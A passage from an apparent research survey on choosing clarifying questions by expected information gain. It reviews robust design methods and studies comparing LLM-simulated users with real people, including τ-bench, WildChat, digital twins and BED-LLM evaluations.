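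The simple method did worse in both problems. In the regression problem, with ordinary expected information gain as the score, it lost about 10 per cent of what the best design offered, compared with 2.5 per cent for the alternative. Raising the number of simulated outcomes from 16 to 256 reduced the simple method's average loss only from 0.33 to 0.28. This is probably because the researchers kept the other sample, which estimates the overall probability of each outcome, at 16, so simulating more outcomes did not reduce the bias in that estimate.

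### An early test with matched and mismatched answer models

Lee and colleagues compared answer models that differed in how closely they matched the player giving the answers. They used GuessWhat?!, a game in which a questioner must identify which object in a photograph the other player has in mind, usually from about eight candidates. A neural network played the answerer and replied "yes", "no" or "n/a". The questioner used its own answer model to choose among 200 questions by expected information gain.

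The researchers trained some answer models separately from the answerer, on people's answers from the original game, and others on the answerer's replies. Both networks could learn from the whole training set in the "shared" version, while each learned from a different half in the "divided" version. The table gives the percentage of objects identified after five questions.

| Source of the answer model's training replies | Shared data | Divided data |
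|---|---|---|
| People, separately from the answerer | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| The answerer itself | 72.9 | 70.9 |

Learning from the answerer's own replies raised accuracy by 6 points with shared data and 9 with divided data. When the questioner used the answerer's exact probabilities, it identified 82.0 per cent of the objects after ten questions, compared with 78.7 per cent for the best trained model. After three questions, both identified about 64 per cent, which suggests that small prediction errors matter more as a conversation gets longer.

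Some of the advantage came from interpreting replies. When the questioner asked random questions, the answer model could affect only the final guess, but training it on the answerer's replies still raised success from 42.5 to 46.4 per cent. The gain was larger when the model also chose the questions, but this comparison does not exactly separate the two effects, because better questions also give the model more to interpret.

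Lee and colleagues report that the closer match raised the score without noticeably improving the dialogues. The questioner presumably learned, in part, the habits and mistakes of one neural network, which would not help it question a person. However, the method can still work despite a mismatch. When Choudhury and colleagues used a different language model as the answerer in some of their 20 Questions games, BED-LLM still outperformed direct prompting.

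Another of Lee and colleagues' experiments shows that an answerer's mistakes reduce I, the information in the replies themselves, and that even a good answer model cannot restore what is lost. The questioner had to find one picture among 10,000, each made up of 16 small digits in various colours and styles. Its answer model was built from counts of the answerer's replies to 30,000 training examples, so it had good estimates of how often the answerer was wrong. When the answerer recognised every colour, digit and style correctly, the questioner nearly always found the picture in six questions. When the answerer was right 95 per cent of the time on average, the questioner succeeded in 51 per cent of games, and at 90 per cent it succeeded in 39 per cent.

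### Scoring a question by its worst case

A designer who suspects that the probabilities are wrong but doesn't know how can score each question by its lowest gain across a range of plausible probabilities. Statisticians call this *robust design*.

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) uses two blood tests to show how an error in an estimated probability can change which test is more informative. Test A almost never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong 18.4 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy patients. If the patient has a 50 per cent chance of having the disease, each test is expected to provide 0.31 bits of information. If the doctor's estimate could be off by ten percentage points either way, test A's expected gain ranges from 0.28 bits at 40 per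 cent to 0.32 at 60 per cent, while test B's is 0.30 at both. A cautious doctor should therefore choose test B, which gains more in the worst case.

Their method considers every prior within a chosen divergence of the original, called the radius. It approximates the worst case, and the approximation is accurate when the radius is small. For each hypothesis, it measures how far the replies under that hypothesis diverge from the replies overall. Ordinary expected information gain is the average of these figures, and the robust score gives more weight to the small ones. Suppose there are four equally likely goals and each goal fully determines the reply. A question that singles out one goal gains 2 bits if that goal is the real one and 0.42 bits otherwise, so it averages 0.81. As the radius grows, its robust score falls towards 0.42. A question that splits the goals evenly gains 1 bit whichever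 goal is real, so its score stays at 1.

The program already has these figures, so the calculation needs no further calls to a language model. Choosing the radius is more difficult, and Go and Isaac found no general way to set it in advance. In one of their tests, a moderate radius corrected scores that a small sample had inflated. In another, the original scores were too low but still ranked the best experiment highest. When the researchers used the opposite correction to raise those scores, a different experiment ranked first.

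This version of robust design also protects only against a wrong prior, because Go and Isaac treat the answer likelihoods as certain. They give a formula that would cover errors in both the prior and the likelihoods, but they don't explore it. They note that it would be even more cautious.

Abdulsamad and colleagues do cover both. They describe a game in which an opponent may alter the joint probabilities of hypotheses and replies, within a fixed budget of divergence from the model, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The best defence changes the score and also the update, which becomes

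m(h | r) ∝ p(h) × m(r | h)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 suits a trusted model, and a lower value makes each reply count for less. For the question about length, setting α to 0.5 reduces the loss from 1.00 bit to 0.13. But the same setting also reduces the gain when the model is right, from 0.71 bits to 0.60 for the question about rows.

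In their simulations, lowering α usually reduced the error, up to a point. When the program divided 100 people between two groups, the typical error in the final estimate fell from 0.106 with the standard method to 0.071 with α at about 0.15. With α at 0.011, the most cautious setting they tried, the error rose to 0.120, worse than with the standard method. In the regression problem, the robust method cut the error from 0.68 to 0.46 when the designs were random, but only from 0.257 to 0.247 when it also chose the designs, because good designs had already removed most of the error that a more cautious update could correct.

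Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a function that gives suspicious data less weight, both when choosing the experiment and when interpreting the result. In one demonstration, a program tried to locate two hidden objects from measurements of signal strength. When some measurements were corrupted, only the new method found both objects. Across their experiments, the new method was about as good as the standard one when the model was right and usually better when the model was wrong. The function they mainly study needs numerical measurements, because its weights depend on how far a value is from the expected one, and this distance isn't defined for a yes or a no. They also discuss a simpler alternative, raising the likelihood to a power, which would work for yes/no replies.

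### Finding the questions that the model predicts badly

Robust scores can still rank the wrong question first. With α at 0.5, the robust score of Abdulsamad and colleagues is 0.74 bits for the question about length and 0.48 bits for the question about rows, so both scores have fallen but their order is the same. The method measures the opponent's budget from the model's own predictions, and moving a prediction from 0.99 to 0.70 uses more of that budget than moving it from 0.95 to 0.70. More confident predictions are therefore harder for the opponent to change, even when the confidence is unwarranted.

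*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about experiments in general. It finds that when the model is wrong, an experiment must be informative, represent the conditions in which people will use the results, and avoid amplifying the model's errors. The question about length amplifies those errors. The paper's method balances the three aims, but adjusting one also shifts the others. The analysis relies on an upper bound on the error, and the paper leaves open how close that bound is to the actual error.

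To rank the question about length lower, the assistant needs evidence that its predictions for that question are poor. Padmakumar and Mooney gave their system for finding clothes this kind of evidence. A learned policy chose which attribute to ask about, such as "pink" or "sleeveless". For each attribute, it received the expected information gain and a measure of how accurately the image classifier had recognised that attribute in labelled photographs. The policy could therefore learn to avoid a question with high expected information gain if the classifier was unreliable for that attribute. It could also ask the user for labelled examples of an attribute that the classifier recognised poorly, which would improve later predictions.

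Their measure of accuracy depends on already labelled photographs. The spreadsheet assistant would need an equivalent record of how people answered questions about length and what they turned out to want.

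## How do simulated users differ from real ones, and can the gap be narrowed?

Few designers have records of both what people answered and what they turned out to want, so most research on the realism of simulated replies compares whole conversations. Researchers collect one set from people and another from language models told to play users, then count the differences. Some of these differences would badly distort an assistant's scores for its questions, while others would hardly affect them.

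### Manner and content

Suppose the spreadsheet assistant asks "Should any rows be removed?" A person types "yep", and a simulated user writes "Yes, please! I would really appreciate it if you could remove some of the rows." The replies differ in *manner* (length, politeness and tone) but have the same *content*, because both mean yes. Content covers which option users choose, what they volunteer beyond the question, and how often they answer "I don't know".

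If the possible replies are fixed, manner mostly drops out of the calculation. Let r be the option that a reply expresses and w its wording. The probability of the whole reply is

p(r, w | h) = p(r | h) × p(w | r, h)

If users who choose the same option word it similarly whatever their goal, the last factor is equal for every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the assistant needs only p(r | h), the answer likelihood it already has. When the wording does depend on the goal, ignoring it loses some information but doesn't mislead the assistant. Wording can do more harm in a system that scores free text. A model whose simulated users write polite sentences will give "yep" a tiny probability under every hypothesis, and accidental differences between those probabilities can change the result.

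Errors in the content of simulated answers make the table of answer likelihoods wrong. Suppose a share d of users would reply "I don't know" whatever their goal. The question's expected gain is then (1 − d) times what it would be if everybody answered. The question about rows has an expected gain of 0.71 bits if everyone can answer it, but only 0.43 if 40 per cent of users don't know. A question with a gain of 0.5 bits that everyone can answer would then be better, but an answer model that never predicts "I don't know" would rank it below the question about rows.

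A person may also volunteer information, for example by replying "yes, the duplicates", which reveals the goal and is far more informative than a plain yes. As in training, if a simulated user volunteers the goal after every question, good and poor questions look alike.

*CIGAsk* trains a model to ask clarifying questions by rewarding each question according to how informative the simulated user's reply is. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares three simulators that all received the same hidden goal, which provides a small test of how replies with the wrong content affect training. The trained model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of the ambiguous requests with GPT-4o as the simulated user, 86 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only 46 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers read the replies in eight ambiguous cases and found that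 the 7-billion model's replies fitted the hidden goal in all eight, and the 3-billion model's in one. Eight cases are very few, but a plausible explanation is that a good question earns no reward when the reply contradicts the goal, so the model learns to stop asking.

One safeguard is to write down in advance what the simulated user wants. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), which covers clarifying questions in software development, gives its simulator a detailed list of requirements that people have checked. The paper argues that a realistic user needs more than correct answers, because people differ in what they disclose and when they change their minds. It therefore also gives the simulator personas based on real interactions.

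### The same customer-service tasks with people and simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difference on τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. In each task, a simulated customer follows instructions about what to ask of an airline or a shop, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The researchers replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who role-played 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which showed how much people differ from one another. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

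The researchers compared customers on four dimensions of behaviour:

- *Communication style* is mostly manner, such as message length and politeness.
- *Information pattern* is how much specific detail the customer gives, and how early.
- *Clarification* covers expressions of doubt or certainty, requests for explanation, and objections such as "are you sure?"
- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

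The table gives some of the largest differences. UserLM-8b is a model trained specifically to write users' messages.

| Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
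| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

For each measure, the researchers calculated a similarity score from the simulator's value M and the human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal values score 100. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, which scores 67. An overall index averages the four dimensions with two other measures: how closely the assistant's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

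The rates in the clarification finding can't be used as the probabilities of "I don't know" in an answer model, although the finding seems the most relevant to answer likelihoods because estimating them requires knowing how often people are unsure. The measure counts phrases such as "maybe", "I think" and "not sure", but a user who says "I think so" has still answered yes, so part of the difference is only in phrasing. The participants were also following written instructions. They might not know an order number, but they had no reason to be unsure what they wanted, whereas the owner of a messy spreadsheet might be.

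The scores are also limited as evidence about answer likelihoods because they compare overall rates of behaviour, not replies to the same question from users with the same goal. A simulator could express doubt at the right rate, in 7.3 per cent of its messages, but after the wrong questions.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for assistants. The assistant completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, gave a user ID when the first attempt at identification failed, and answered "I am not sure" when asked about the order. This took eight turns. GPT-4o, which wrote full sentences and confirmed every detail, took three.

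Simulated customers could make clarifying questions seem either more or less useful than they really are. A test may undervalue clarification if the customers provide every detail at the start, because that leaves less to ask about. But if they answer every question promptly and correctly, each question looks more useful than it would be with real people.

A low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, either. All four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation produced success rates below 63.6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The database check is also imperfect, since the participants judged as successful 71 per cent of the interactions that failed it.

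The size of the gap depends on who the people are. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another comparison on τ-bench, simulated and human customers wrote messages of similar length, but 39.2 per cent of the simulated messages were polite, against 19.9 per cent of the human ones. Simulated customers asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their messages and human customers in 9.8 per cent, but Nigerian participants did so in only 4.3 per cent. A simulator tuned to match the average customer would therefore still misrepresent some groups.

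### Which behaviours simulators miss and invent

Counting features such as polite words and order numbers misses any differences that researchers didn't think to count. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) instead grouped conversations by behaviour. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. For each conversation, they gave each of 24 simulators a summary of the person's goal and had it hold a new conversation with an assistant.

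A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, real or simulated. It covered the user's writing style, the function of each message, such as informing or agreeing, and how the user made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. A program turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 87 per cent of the time.

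If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, two Kullback–Leibler divergences measure different faults. D(P ‖ Q) is large when the simulator misses behaviour that is common among people. D(Q ‖ P) is large when it invents behaviour that is rare among them. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with their average and so responds to both faults:

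JS = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

As a baseline, the researchers compared the real conversations with those of other people who had similar goals. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator for coding was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.246. For writing, UserLM-8b was closest at 0.411, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.466. But UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, and its training data overlapped with the test conversations, so its score may make it seem closer to real users than it is.

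For coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some substantive behaviour well, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors. It missed terse, businesslike exchanges and blunt orders, and added too much enthusiasm, with excessive thanks, greetings and farewells. Across the simulators, simulated users also resembled real ones more in how they made requests and gave background information than in style. Much of the difference this method detects is therefore in manner, which matters little to an answer model with fixed options. However, the function of each message also differed considerably, and function includes content such as whether the user agrees or supplies information.

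Mehri and colleagues then combined simulators by choosing one of two at random for each conversation. A pair can cover behaviour that one model alone would miss. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the coding divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, removing about 9 per cent of the excess over the human baseline. For writing, the reduction was less than 2 per cent. The largest drop in coding divergence was 0.034, from pairing UserLM-8b with gpt-oss-120b. Combining two models with similar behaviour didn't help, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to the better-performing gemma-4-31B-it made the match worse.

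An answer model can average the probabilities from two language models. As with averaging over wordings, this helps only if the mistakes differ. Many pairs of models probably make similar mistakes, since 30 per cent of the pairs that Mehri and colleagues compared behaved very similarly.

### Rewriting the prompt or retraining the model

Prompting a simulator to act more like a person does not necessarily narrow the gap. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt that told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average difference between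 the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, over groups of similarly difficult tasks, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared changes to the prompt with changes to the model itself, for conversations in which people search for information with an assistant. The default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A classifier trained to tell real messages from simulated ones had an *AUC* of 0.88 against the default simulator. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random real message as more human than a random simulated one, so 0.5 is chance.

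AutoSim repeatedly compares its messages with real ones, proposes changes to itself, and keeps a change only if the match on separate data doesn't get worse. When it could edit only the prompt, it shortened the messages to 11.0 words but raised politeness to 39 per cent, against 12 per cent for real users. No prompt brought the AUC of a classifier that separates simulated messages from real ones much below 0.85. Adding examples of real messages to the prompt made the length almost exactly right, at 12.3 words, but the AUC was still 0.94.

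Retraining a small model on real messages reduced the AUC to 0.45. The researchers then ran four rounds in which the model generated several messages and trained on those the classifier scored as most human. The AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50, so by this measure nearly all the gain came from the initial training on real messages.

Three people also read complete dialogues and tried to identify the simulated user. They identified the default simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the retrained one in only 4 to 11. Random guessing would get about 15 right, and a score of 4 is far too low to be chance. At least one reader apparently noticed a difference but took the simulated user for the person, although Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret the results as failure to tell the two apart. The "real" messages may have contributed to the mistake, because the organisers of the search test wrote them,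 not ordinary users.

The retrained model's mix of message types was also closer to that of real users. The researchers used classifiers to sort messages into new requests, refinements, feedback and clarifications. Between 34 and 46 per cent of the default simulator's messages would have to change category to match the real mix, compared with 7 per cent of the retrained model's. The classifiers often disagreed about individual messages, so only the overall mix is informative.

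The effect on testing was largest for difficult searches. In one collection of 116 turns, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86 per cent of the time. In those cases, the default simulator's queries found a relevant passage 57 per cent of the time, and the retrained model's did so 14 per cent of the time. Testing with the default simulator overstated the search engine's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.136. Telling the simulator to be brief reduced the error only to 0.087, although its queries were then shorter than real ones. The retrained model's error was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. On 41 turns from an easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable error.

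Correcting the simulated users' writing style left most of the error, because a short query can still be for the wrong thing. The same could happen with clarifying questions. A prompt that changes "Yes, absolutely!" to "yep" may leave the estimated probability of a yes just as wrong. But the figures are for users who write search queries, so they don't show whether retraining would make predicted answers to a clarifying question more accurate.

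### Models trained to speak as users

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's next message in a conversation rather than the assistant's. GPT-4o first summarised the user's goal in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The model then learned to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation when the real user had done so. The summaries left out details so that the model couldn't simply copy its messages from them.

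The main measure was *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. On a separate collection of real conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 when given the goal, compared with 20.8 for the best model the researchers had not trained themselves.

Without the goal, UserLM-8b's perplexity was 14.9, so knowing the goal saved almost exactly 1 bit per token. This saving is the average logarithm of p(r | h) / p(r), the ratio that defines expected information gain when entropy is measured over replies. Perplexity is therefore a more relevant test of an answer model than any count of polite words. But GPT-4o wrote the goal after reading the whole conversation, so the goal may have contained hints that an assistant's hypothesis would not.

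Perplexity also reflects both how users word an answer and which answer they give. At a perplexity of 7.4, a 13-token message carries about 38 bits of surprise, and the choice between yes and no accounts for at most about 1 of them. A model can therefore lower its perplexity greatly by learning how people type, without getting better at predicting which option they choose.

Naous and colleagues got better results when they started from a *base model*, one not yet trained to behave as an assistant. In a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues also found that a small base model matched people more closely than its assistant version. Assistant training may therefore make a model behave less like a user, so base models are worth trying as answer models. However, a closer match in conversation doesn't guarantee better predictions of yes-or-no answers.

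Trained user models tend to lose track of the goal, as UserLM-8b did on τ-bench. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) addressed this by rewarding manner and content separately. They first trained their model, UserLM-2.0, on real users' messages. They then trained it in practice conversations, where a language model checked how much of the goal it had conveyed and a small classifier judged whether its messages looked real. With a fixed classifier, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

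A conversation counted as valid if it had no basic faults such as copying the goal word for word, conveyed at least 80 per cent of the goal, ended explicitly and was classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met all these conditions for 46.2 per cent of goals, and the best earlier simulator for 14.1 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol, a general assistant model, conveyed its goals well, but a detector classified its conversations as human-written only 10.2 per cent of the time. The content check covers only whether the user's requirements came up, not whether a person with that goal would have answered a particular question the same way.

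*HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to match a user's opinion and emotion instead of their exact words. Participants who wrote responses to online posts and compared them with simulated ones found HumanLM more likely than the alternatives to share their position and their main reasons for it. But a version trained on opinions had the lowest overall index of all 31 simulators on τ-bench, at 46.9. The same version resembled people almost as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations, so a simulator's realism in one task is poor evidence of its realism in another.

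### What assistants learn from different simulators

When a simulator is used to train assistants, its realism matters because it affects the assistant that people eventually use. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, keeping the training method and the models that graded its responses the same. Some simulators were ordinary language models told to play a user, and another had been retrained on WildChat users' messages.

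Language models judged the trained assistants' responses to WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The table shows the share of comparisons each trained assistant won against the original, adjusted for ties.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Language model told to play a user | 55.4% |
| The same, starting from real first messages | 59.9% |
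| Language model given varied personas | 61.3% |
| Model retrained on users' messages | 68.4% |

The test requests came from the same source as the messages used to train the last simulator, although the researchers kept the two sets separate. Their study with 283 people is a more independent test. Participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they chose between two assistants' responses without knowing which was which. The assistant trained against the simple role-playing model won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained against the retrained simulator won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

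Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the retrained simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on WildBench from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger model trained on users' messages learns their behaviour more accurately.

Testing with the simple role-player as the user hid most of the difference between an assistant trained against it and one trained against the retrained simulator. The two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 in that test, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the retrained simulator as the user. Researchers who train a model to ask clarifying questions can run the same check by testing it with a simulator it wasn't trained against.

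These results don't transfer directly to answer likelihoods, because the assistants learned to write better responses, not to choose questions by expected information gain. The advantage was also greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Still, the study shows that using a larger or more capable model to role-play users isn't a reliable substitute for data from people.

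### Predicting one person's answers from a profile

Research on *digital twins* is closer to the answer model's task. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about one person and predicts that person's answers to new questions. This information serves as a hypothesis, like the paragraphs about film tastes in BED-LLM. The answers usually come from fixed options, so their style hardly matters.

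The tasks still differ, because a twin is meant to predict what one person will choose, while an answer model has to estimate the share of people fitting a description who would choose each option. If 60 per cent of those people would say yes, the model is right to give yes a probability of 0.6, even though predicting "yes" for each of them would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from text the person has written. Many models had a low average error, but their predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own defaults. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

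This fault would be serious in an answer model. Suppose 80 per cent of people would say yes to "Do you enjoy comedies?" A model that gives yes a probability of 0.8 for every profile is perfectly calibrated over the whole population, and always guessing yes is right 80 per cent of the time. But because its predictions are the same under every hypothesis, the question's score is zero. If the true probabilities were 0.98 for half of the profiles and 0.62 for the other half, asking the question would gain 0.17 bits, and the assistant could not discover this from the average error.

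People also sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this by dividing a twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the twin predicts 68 per cent correctly, the adjusted accuracy is 0.85. This score can still overstate how well the twin captures an individual. If 68 per cent of people choose the most common answer, a model that ignores the profile and always predicts that answer also scores 0.85.

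How consistently people repeat their answers also limits answer likelihoods. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a yes/no question, gives it with the same probability each time, and repeats their first answer after two weeks 80 per cent of the time. The probability of giving the usual answer is then about 0.89, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.8. Even an assistant that knew everyone's usual answer should not predict a reply with more confidence than that. If usual answers were evenly divided between yes and no, a reply would give at most about 0.49 bits of information about a person's usual answer.

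Several studies use Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 people answered 500 questions over three rounds. Researchers set 88 of these questions aside for testing. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) scores its predictions separately against people's answers from two rounds, so that a method can't score well just by fitting random variation in one round's answers.

How designers describe a person also affects accuracy. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that in earlier work, summaries of interviews predicted people's answers almost as well as the full transcripts, but a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the complete record. The paper's own method divides the evidence into a person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. With one of the two models tested, the resulting profile was more accurate than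 an unstructured one of the same length, and on pricing questions it was more accurate with both. Like a summary, a hypothesis such as "likes thoughtful dramas" may leave out what an answer model needs to predict the next reply.

Prompts for digital twins don't always produce probabilities. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) prompts the model to think and answer as a specific person, using that person's earlier answers as evidence. It also sets the temperature to zero, so the model chooses its most probable token at each step and gives a single answer per person. An answer model could use the same profile, but it would have to read or estimate the probability of every option. A designer with enough past respondents could instead train a model on their answers to the same questions, so that it learns which answers tend to occur together.

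## Has the method been tested on real people's answers?

In several studies, people answered questions that a program chose by expected information gain, and the questions usually helped. But the predicted replies in those studies came from a formula, annotators or a model for images. When a general-purpose language model supplies the answer likelihoods, the user in the test is usually simulated by another language model. How much we can learn from such a test depends on how closely the simulated user resembles the answer model.

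### When one model both predicts and replies

Suppose again that the spreadsheet's owner is equally likely to want duplicates removed or the formatting fixed. One assistant asks whether any rows should be removed and correctly expects 95 per cent of users to give the reply that fits their goal. Another asks whether the spreadsheet is too long and expects 99 per cent of users to give the reply that fits their goal, but only 70 per cent will. Each assistant gets one reply and acts on the goal it then considers more likely.

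| Question | Right goal when the answer model plays the user | Right goal with people |
|---|---|---|
| Should any rows be removed? | 95% | 95% |
| Is the spreadsheet too long? | 99% | 70% |

The simulated test ranks the worse assistant first. Running more simulated conversations would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

If the answer model also simulates the user, the test checks the assistant's arithmetic but not how well the model predicts people's answers. The model's predictions are then correct by construction, so the actual gain equals the expected information gain. The question about length gains the predicted 0.92 bits in such a test, although it loses 1.00 bit with people.

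Factual mistakes go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a language model wrongly treats a seahorse as not being a fish. If the hidden animal is a seahorse, the simulated user answers no to "Is it a fish?", as the answer model predicted, and the game continues normally. A person would say yes. If the answer model gave yes a probability of 0.1, below the threshold of BED-LLM's filter, the filter would remove the seahorse from the list for the rest of the game. If people gave such replies to 2 per cent of questions, independently each time, the true target would still be on the list after 20 questions in 67 per cent of games. At 5 per cent, it would still be there in 36 per cent.

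Choudhury and colleagues measured BED-LLM's success rates in the 18 combinations of model and target set by having a separate copy of the questioner's model play the user. These games are still informative. Direct prompting faced the same simulated user, so an unusually predictable user doesn't explain all of BED-LLM's lead. The games could also have exposed faults unrelated to predicted replies, such as a poor list of hypotheses. But BED-LLM uses hundreds of predicted replies per turn to choose questions and filter hypotheses, so it probably benefits more than direct prompting does from a user whose answers match those predictions, and its lead is likely to be smaller with real people.

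### A different model as the user

BED-LLM still outperformed direct prompting in both 20 Questions and the film task when Choudhury and colleagues had a different language model play the user. So the method does not depend on a model questioning a copy of itself.

This shows that the method is robust to another language model, but not that it is robust to people. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose an answer model mispredicts people's replies to 10 out of 100 yes/no questions. A second model, which plays the user, also gets 10 wrong, including six of the same questions. The two models disagree on eight questions, so the mismatch looks about as large as the one with people. But only four of those disagreements are the answer model's mistakes. The other four are the simulated user's, and the test misses the six mistakes that both models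 make.

The film task also uses real people's opinions only indirectly. o3 wrote each user profile from a person's real MovieLens ratings, as a paragraph of about five to seven sentences that named no films. The model playing the user had only this paragraph to work from when it answered the questions and rated the recommendations, so the final score measures agreement with o3's summary rather than with the person's taste. Researchers could hide some of each person's ratings from o3, have the assistant rank those films after its questions, and compare the ranking with the hidden ratings. The replies would still be simulated, but the score would depend on a real person's ratings.

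Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) had less success with BED-LLM in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They ran their own version on Choudhury and colleagues' list of 100 animals. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, asked the questions, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model played the user. With the 14-billion model, BED-LLM identified fewer animals than direct prompting did.

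The two teams measured success differently. Hartmann and colleagues required the questioner to name the animal within its 20 questions, while Choudhury and colleagues recorded its best guess after each turn without counting the guess as a question. A reimplementation can also differ from the original in ways that affect the results. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that BED-LLM will keep its advantage whenever the questioner and user change.

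### A user who stops paying attention

A simulated user can also behave in ways that the answer model does not predict. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests its system, REVOIR, with such a user. REVOIR asks a question only if it predicts that the reply will improve its final answer enough to justify the extra conversation. The test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions.

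At each turn, REVOIR generates five hypotheses about what the user meant and five candidate questions, then simulates one reply for each pairing of hypothesis and question. In the tests, GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, while the assistant predicted replies with its own language model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and a different prompt.

The researchers then made the simulated user inattentive, with a 20 per cent chance at each turn of dismissing the question with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." They did not change the answer model to predict such replies. They ran the test with two Llama models as the assistant and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. When the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, REVOIR had the highest score with both models. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR with the smaller model scored within 0.004 of a version that maximised expected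 information gain and asked about half as many questions. With the larger model, REVOIR had the highest score and needed the fewest questions and corrections.

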